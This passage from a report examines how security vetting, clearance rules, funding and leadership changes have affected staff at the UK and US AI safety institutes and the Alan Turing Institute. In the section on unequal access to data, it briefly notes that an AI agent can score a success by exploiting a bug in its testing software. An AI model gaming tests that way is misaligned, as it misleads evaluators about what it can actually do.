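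Narayan did not list all the models or say whether American officials would still test each one first, how much time AISI would have, or whether it could publish its findings. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, which made it awkward for them to explain what had been restored. None of these reports quotes an American official on the reversal. The underlying arrangements with the companies are voluntary, so a company could also decline to take part for its own reasons.

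Narayan acknowledged that this was fragile, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI is in a stronger position with models that anyone can download, because it needs nobody's permission to examine them. These include many of the Chinese models that most interest the US government.

### The agreement with Australia

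Britain's agreement with Australia is simpler, because neither side controls what the other most needs. Narayan and Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, signed it in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* lists its terms. AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute will share information on what advanced models can do, including in cyberattacks, and will do research and develop good testing practice together. The agreement also makes staff exchanges possible.

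The department does not mention access to models. The two institutes can share test methods and findings, but AISI could not pass on an American company's unreleased model without the company's consent. A delay in Washington would therefore hold up work in both countries.

The clearance rules would also limit staff exchanges. An Australian researcher who came to London for a year could join AISI's open research fairly easily, but she would not normally meet the residence condition for SC posts. The two governments could agree to recognise each other's vetting for exchanges, but the department does not say whether they have.

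## What has security work done to teams of researchers and civil servants?

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist until 2026, has described mixed teams that worked well together. He also wrote that friction with government had eased during his two years there, a period that included the turn towards security. Vetting rules could still divide a team in several ways, but most of these are inferred from the rules, not reported by staff. Senior people have left both institutes since 2025, including Irving, who left for family reasons. At the US institute, the 2025 staff cuts, repeated changes of director and a small budget are more likely causes of departures than clearances.

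### One scientist's account, 2024 and 2026

Irving had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he started at AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, written that year, he praised "a great mixture between civil service, policy, ML, and other sciences". He had been impressed by his conversations with people in diplomacy, policy and law. He found that colleagues shared goals and disagreed mainly about strategy and details.

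In 2026, when he was about to leave, he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that his favourite experiences included meetings where machine-learning researchers, civil servants and lawyers worked out how the government should deal with AI. He thought that government friction had "in many ways reduced over time", because officials tend to give more freedom to people who have used it to get results. The Civil Service Commission similarly described the extra hiring exceptions it gave AISI as "earned autonomy".

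Ministers renamed the institute between Irving's two essays. If the change had split teams throughout AISI, he would probably have noticed, because by the end he was dividing most of his time among its research teams. But he also had reasons to stress what was good, since he was urging readers to apply, some of them for his own job, and planned to stay on as an adviser. He worked on alignment and safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use), which need little secret material. Neither essay mentions clearances, and a junior researcher on the chemistry and biology team might have described the change differently.

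### How clearance can divide a team

The simplest example is a meeting that only part of a team can attend. AISI's *Cyber Security researcher* advert describes a single team of cybersecurity researchers, machine-learning researchers and engineers, and says the institute would also consider experts in threat intelligence. Suppose eight such people are planning a test and three of them hold SC. When one of the three needs to discuss a SECRET report, the other five must leave the room, or the three must meet again later. If the three then change the plan, the other five learn what to build but not why. The advert documents the mix of people, but the divided meeting is inferred from the rules on SECRET material.

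Unequal access to data could do more damage to the research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can get the right result despite making a serious mistake, and a tester will find the mistake only by reading every step. If an agent runs in a classified environment, uncleared colleagues may see only its score. If they wrote the testing software, they would not be able to tell whether the agent had succeeded by exploiting a bug in it. Kapoor was not talking about secret work, so applying his point to it is an inference too.

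Classified work also physically separates people from their colleagues. AISI offers hybrid working, but staff cannot take SECRET files home. *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a summary of another AISI job advert, lists a minimum of three days a week in the London office. Someone who spends two of those days in a secure room has one left to work beside the rest of the team. AISI has not published how its staff divide their time, and most of them may never face this problem.

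Managers could have a harder time still. AISI sets vetting levels by post, so a research lead recruited from abroad could supervise an engineer who has a higher clearance than she does. She might then be unable to read his analysis, notice an error in it or judge whether he deserved promotion. A cleared manager from another team could review that part of his work, but might know much less about machine learning. AISI can avoid this problem by choosing leads who are eligible for the same clearance as their staff. That would leave fewer candidates for senior posts, and Britain's residence rules would most affect people who had built their careers in California.

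Junior staff without clearance would lose some of their training. Irving recommended AISI to people early in their careers partly because "world-class research leaders" would mentor them. Junior researchers learn much of their work by watching experienced ones decide which results to distrust or which experiments to drop, and those without clearance can't watch when these decisions are made in a secure room. Irving's testimony is evidence that mentoring at AISI is good, at least in open research, but the claim that secure work interrupts it is again an inference from the access rules.

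The effect on academic careers is easier to check, because publications are public. AISI promises staff "opportunities to publish and collaborate externally", and the agentic-risk advert offered both outside publication and work with national-security officials. Staff have published even on dangerous subjects. Christ Church, Oxford's *Professor Gal and colleagues make major advance in open-source AI safety* describes a joint project by Oxford, AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The team filtered potentially harmful knowledge out of a language model's training data, and the resulting model resisted later attempts to teach it that knowledge. The college considered the method especially valuable for research on biological threats, yet the researchers published their paper openly.

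Work that stays inside government earns no such credit. Irving wrote that much of AISI's influence was "behind the scenes", and added, "I assure you it is happening". Readers may well believe a scientist with his record, but an early-career researcher applying for a lectureship could not expect a university to accept the same assurance about two years of unpublished tests, whether classified or merely confidential. The reported halt to publication at the US institute would keep unclassified assessments from public view too, so a researcher there could be left without a public record of her work even if she never did classified work.

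The best-documented harm to teams at either parent organisation came from a rule about nationality. In early 2026, NIST managers told foreign guests that their time was limited. An outside collaborator told Physics Today that some group leaders expected to lose eight or more people as a result. A graduate student said a foreign colleague had spent several years building an experiment. Without that colleague, the student said, it would sit idle for months or the remaining staff would take it apart for parts. Maya Miklos, an American doctoral student, expected even US citizens to become harder to recruit.

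These were physicists, and NIST later denied that there was a fixed limit. But the same thing could happen to an AI team if officials classified a project after it began. The person who wrote the test software might no longer be allowed to use it, and documentation rarely contains everything its author knows.

### What researchers and officials gain

A specialist in security threats can stop a team from testing the wrong thing. Suppose biologists spend months measuring whether a model can help design a virus. A specialist who has studied failed plots might tell them that the plotters usually got stuck much earlier, when they tried to buy equipment or keep material alive. The biologists would then add those steps to the test. Some of this knowledge is public, so the specialist may be able to help even colleagues without clearance.

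AISI promises applicants such contact. It says they will work with experts in national security and, in the agentic-risk advert, that they will build threat models (descriptions of who might cause harm and how) with those experts. MI5's decision to draw on AISI for its new assessment centre is stronger evidence of contact than these promises, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary AISI researcher meets an intelligence officer.

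Teams also gain from recruiting intelligence officials. Transformer expected Adam Beaumont's appointment as interim director to strengthen AISI's partnerships with the agencies he had come from. He had worked in government since 2007 and could presumably approach officials whom a newcomer from a technology company would not know about. He returned to GCHQ after about a year. AISI lost his daily help, but GCHQ regained a senior official who had run an AI laboratory full of outsiders and knew what they could do.

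Ministers may also trust findings more when they come from an institute close to the security agencies, though neither of the two examples of influence Irving gives depended on secrecy. In his first days at AISI, months before its renaming, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of promises AI companies made in 2024. More recently, AISI's results on Anthropic's Mythos model attracted wide attention in the British and other governments, and anyone could read about that work. Government access and good research seem to have been enough to get governments to listen to AISI.

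An official who receives an assessment marked SECRET may take the marking as a sign of quality and trust the finding more than it deserves, even though fewer people have been able to check it. Academics and the company that made the model can criticise a published test, but for a classified one the institute has to find cleared critics who did not take part in the work.

Money is the clearest gain from the security mission, at least in Britain. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October 2026. The government said the whole package, which included £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological dangers, was needed to resist "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Recent events probably helped win the funding as much as the institute's name did. Two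 days before the announcement, governments and companies had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large part of the web.

### Who left, and why

The table lists senior departures for which someone has given a public explanation.

| Person | Post | Left | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Director, AISI | 2025 | Promotion within the parent department |
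| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, AISI | 2026 | Family reasons; moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, AISI | 2026 | Return to GCHQ |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, AISI | September 2026 | Personal circumstances; remains as vice-chair |
| Collin Burns | Director, CAISI | April 2026 | The department chose someone else; press reports cite his ties to Anthropic |
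| Chris Fall | Director, CAISI | July 2026 | An official said the post was always meant to be temporary |

People who cite "personal circumstances" when they leave a job may have other reasons, and what they do next is a partial check. Leung took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office, and became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and vice-chair of AISI. She would have been unlikely to accept the security adviser post if she had left because she disliked security work.

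Irving moved to a new non-profit, Resolution, which he and colleagues launched under the name Sequent. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, two members of AISI's Alignment Team, are also founders, and more of the team are joining. The founders plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to look for theoretical reasons to trust an AI system before anyone trains it. They want one large organisation so that researchers with different approaches can meet every day and share engineers. They say they did not join an AI company because they want to be free to "yell" if they find that alignment is harder than people hope, and because they think safety teams inside companies pursue too few ideas.

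The founders want independence from companies, though a critic of the security turn might read this as a complaint about government too. Irving still calls AISI one of the best places to work. His new job also fits a change in his view of research outside the companies. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged there, which he now considers "a bad take".

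Clearance is also unlikely to have driven people out of the Alignment Team, because the team's work needs so few secrets. Ministers' neglect of alignment in favour of weapons and hacking seems an unlikely cause too, because the government was still paying for alignment research when AISI lost experienced people in the field. The Alignment Project, the team's fund for outside researchers, began after the renaming and grew to £30 million.

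Yarin Gal's case is harder to judge. AISI's careers page lists him as a former research director and gives no reason for his departure. He is a professor at Oxford, and academics often return to their universities after a period in government.

Some founders left before either government turned its institute towards security. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped to create the British institute, resigned from the civil service in August 2024 (UKTN, 2024), six months before the institute was renamed. He had spent two years setting up the institute, the Bletchley Park summit and a national computing resource for AI, and called the work "an honour and a privilege". A new organisation that hires from universities and companies would lose some of those people every year whatever it was called, and the Civil Service Commission's exceptions are meant to bring in specialists "for a fixed period".

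### Dismissals, directors and money in Washington

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025. In her parting message, she told colleagues that no other group in the US government matched their technical skill (Fortune, 2025). NIST's director had left a few weeks earlier, so neither body had a permanent leader. The administration also left the institute's staff out of the delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris.

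Axios reported on 19 February that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff in its programme for the semiconductor industry, and said that the AI institute would be "gutted". The 497 were planned cuts across all of NIST, so the figure doesn't show how many AI researchers lost their jobs. The plan came more than three months before Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it new tasks, so anyone who left because of the plan was not reacting to the new mandate.

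The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that the institute "has experienced departures", without giving a number or any reasons. By then its staff had seen two more directors come and go. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a Commerce Department official who said that Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start. If so, the department had replaced Burns with a temporary director, and by July it was looking for a permanent one again. Fall had previously worked for the Office of Naval Research and the Energy Department, so a lack of security experience probably doesn't explain his short stay.

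Frequent changes of leadership can drive staff away, even if each change has an innocent cause. A new director may cancel a project, renegotiate with a partner agency or take weeks to learn what the staff do. AISI also had three directors within a year, but Ian Hogarth remained its chair, and Leung and Irving kept advisory roles. It also had more money to retain staff.

The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. At the top salary in its December 2025 advert, $195,200, that would pay 51 people and leave nothing for computers, pensions or offices. AISI's budget is thus about $80 million, or roughly £60 million at $1.30 to the pound. Britain's extra £120 million would equal about two years of AISI's current spending, though AFP does not report over how many years the institute will receive it. Irving and his fellow founders hope to raise an initial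 $100 million to $150 million for Resolution, at least ten times the US institute's annual funding.

Low pay limits hiring in both governments, and in Washington the administration's allies complain about it as well as its critics. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a research group founded by former Trump officials, puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000, which it calls a fraction of what companies offer even average AI specialists. It also blames slow hiring. Higher pay would help fill all posts, while a clearance requirement would worsen the shortage only in the few that have one.

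Staff may also wonder what their work is for once companies have their own safety teams and auditors. Logan Koepke, of the civil-rights group Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would then play. A researcher who took a large pay cut to serve the public might reasonably leave if nobody could answer that question, particularly if she could no longer publish her results.

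These causes came close together, and the Associated Press's one phrase about departures isn't enough to separate their effects. For 2025, the cuts and the loss of leaders have the best evidence. For 2026, the shortage of money and the changes of director were publicly known, but any effect of clearances on existing staff is still a guess.

### What happened at the Alan Turing Institute

Another British research body, the Alan Turing Institute, turned more sharply towards defence. Founded in 2015, it is the country's national institute for AI and had worked on subjects such as health and the environment. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, who had renamed AISI five months earlier, told the institute to concentrate on defence and security. According to BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*, he suggested that it overhaul its leadership and made further government investment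 depend on the new plan.

The Alan Turing Institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would step down. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reported that the institute would replace many large research projects with fewer initiatives and do more for defence and national security. Scientists who had joined to work on health might have to change subject or find another employer.

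The trouble began before Kyle's letter. At the end of 2024, more than six months before he sent it, 93 members of staff signed a letter expressing a lack of confidence in the leadership. The later demand for a defence focus came with a threat to the budget.

The change was easier for AISI than for the Turing because most AISI researchers could continue the tests they were already running. This suggests that a security mission disrupts researchers most when it replaces the topic they came to study. In the BBC and Times Higher Education accounts, the conflict at the Turing was over research topics, leadership and funding, not clearances.

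### Keeping uncleared and foreign staff useful

AISI's main method is to set clearance requirements for each post, so it can hire widely for most jobs and only some carry the residence condition. The cleared minority must then answer every question that involves a secret. If a team of twelve has two people with SC and one resigns, all such questions go to the other until AISI finds a successor who has lived in Britain long enough. Setting clearance this way also makes it harder to move staff between posts. Irving could divide his time among most of the research teams, but a researcher newly arrived in Britain who wanted to switch from alignment to a post with SC might have to wait two years, the usual minimum on AISI's careers page, or longer if the advert asked for more.

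Sponsored vetting lets the institute choose people for their talent first and deal with clearance afterwards, but the government has to run the checks and wait for the results. Irving stayed for about two years. For someone who stays that long and needs DV after arriving, a 95-day check would take up about an eighth of the appointment. The US average of 148 days for Top Secret would take up a fifth. Sponsorship is therefore more worthwhile for people who intend to stay, but it is hard to predict who will stay when a company can offer several times the salary.

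Testers can also build an unclassified stand-in for a secret test. Suppose officials want to know whether models could attack a water company's control system whose layout is SECRET. Uncleared engineers could use published manuals to design a fictional system with the same types of equipment. A cleared colleague would check that it was similar enough to the real one, then test several models on both. If the models ranked in the same order on both, the team could use the unclassified version to test later models and publish the method.

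Using an unclassified stand-in requires a second test and repeated comparison of the two. A stand-in that tracked the real system well for last year's models may fail for a new model that relies on a detail the engineers left out. The engineers might never learn which detail, because the explanation would be classified SECRET. The method is weaker still for nuclear weapons, because a question close enough to the real problem to be useful may itself be secret.

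Cleared staff on loan from other agencies can immediately give a research team access to secret knowledge. But the lending agency loses scarce staff, and the institute loses that access when the loan ends. In September 2025 Britain and the US promised to exchange talent between their institutes, as Transformer reported. A British researcher in Washington, however, could not see NOFORN material, and an American in London could not see UK EYES ONLY files. Such visitors would be most useful in open work on test methods, which requires no clearance.

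Paying outside researchers avoids government vetting when the subject is unclassified. UK AISI says the Alignment Project gives grants of up to £1 million and can add computing power and advice from AISI's Alignment Team. A mathematician in any country could therefore contribute without joining the civil service. However, AISI gives up daily control of the research, and its experts have to spend time on other people's projects. The demands on their time have probably grown now that part of the Alignment Team has left for Resolution.

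Outside groups also have security problems. Resolution's founders expect some of the most advanced models to remain restricted for long periods. They think companies may refuse to share these models with an independent group that hasn't invested heavily in protecting them, and may not always be free to decide whether to share them. They argue for a large organisation partly because it can spread the cost of security over many projects. A small university team with an AISI grant can't do that, so it may have to work with older or weaker models.

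None of these methods is quick enough for an emergency unless officials prepare it in advance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that the US government has too few AI security specialists for a crisis and no hiring or clearance process that could bring in outsiders fast enough. Federal hiring typically takes months, and in a crisis days would matter. The government could clear a reserve of university and company researchers before they are needed. It would have to investigate people who might never be called, keep their clearances current and persuade them to accept the intrusion. It would also have to find work that gave each of them a need to know, or they would first see the secret material during the crisis.
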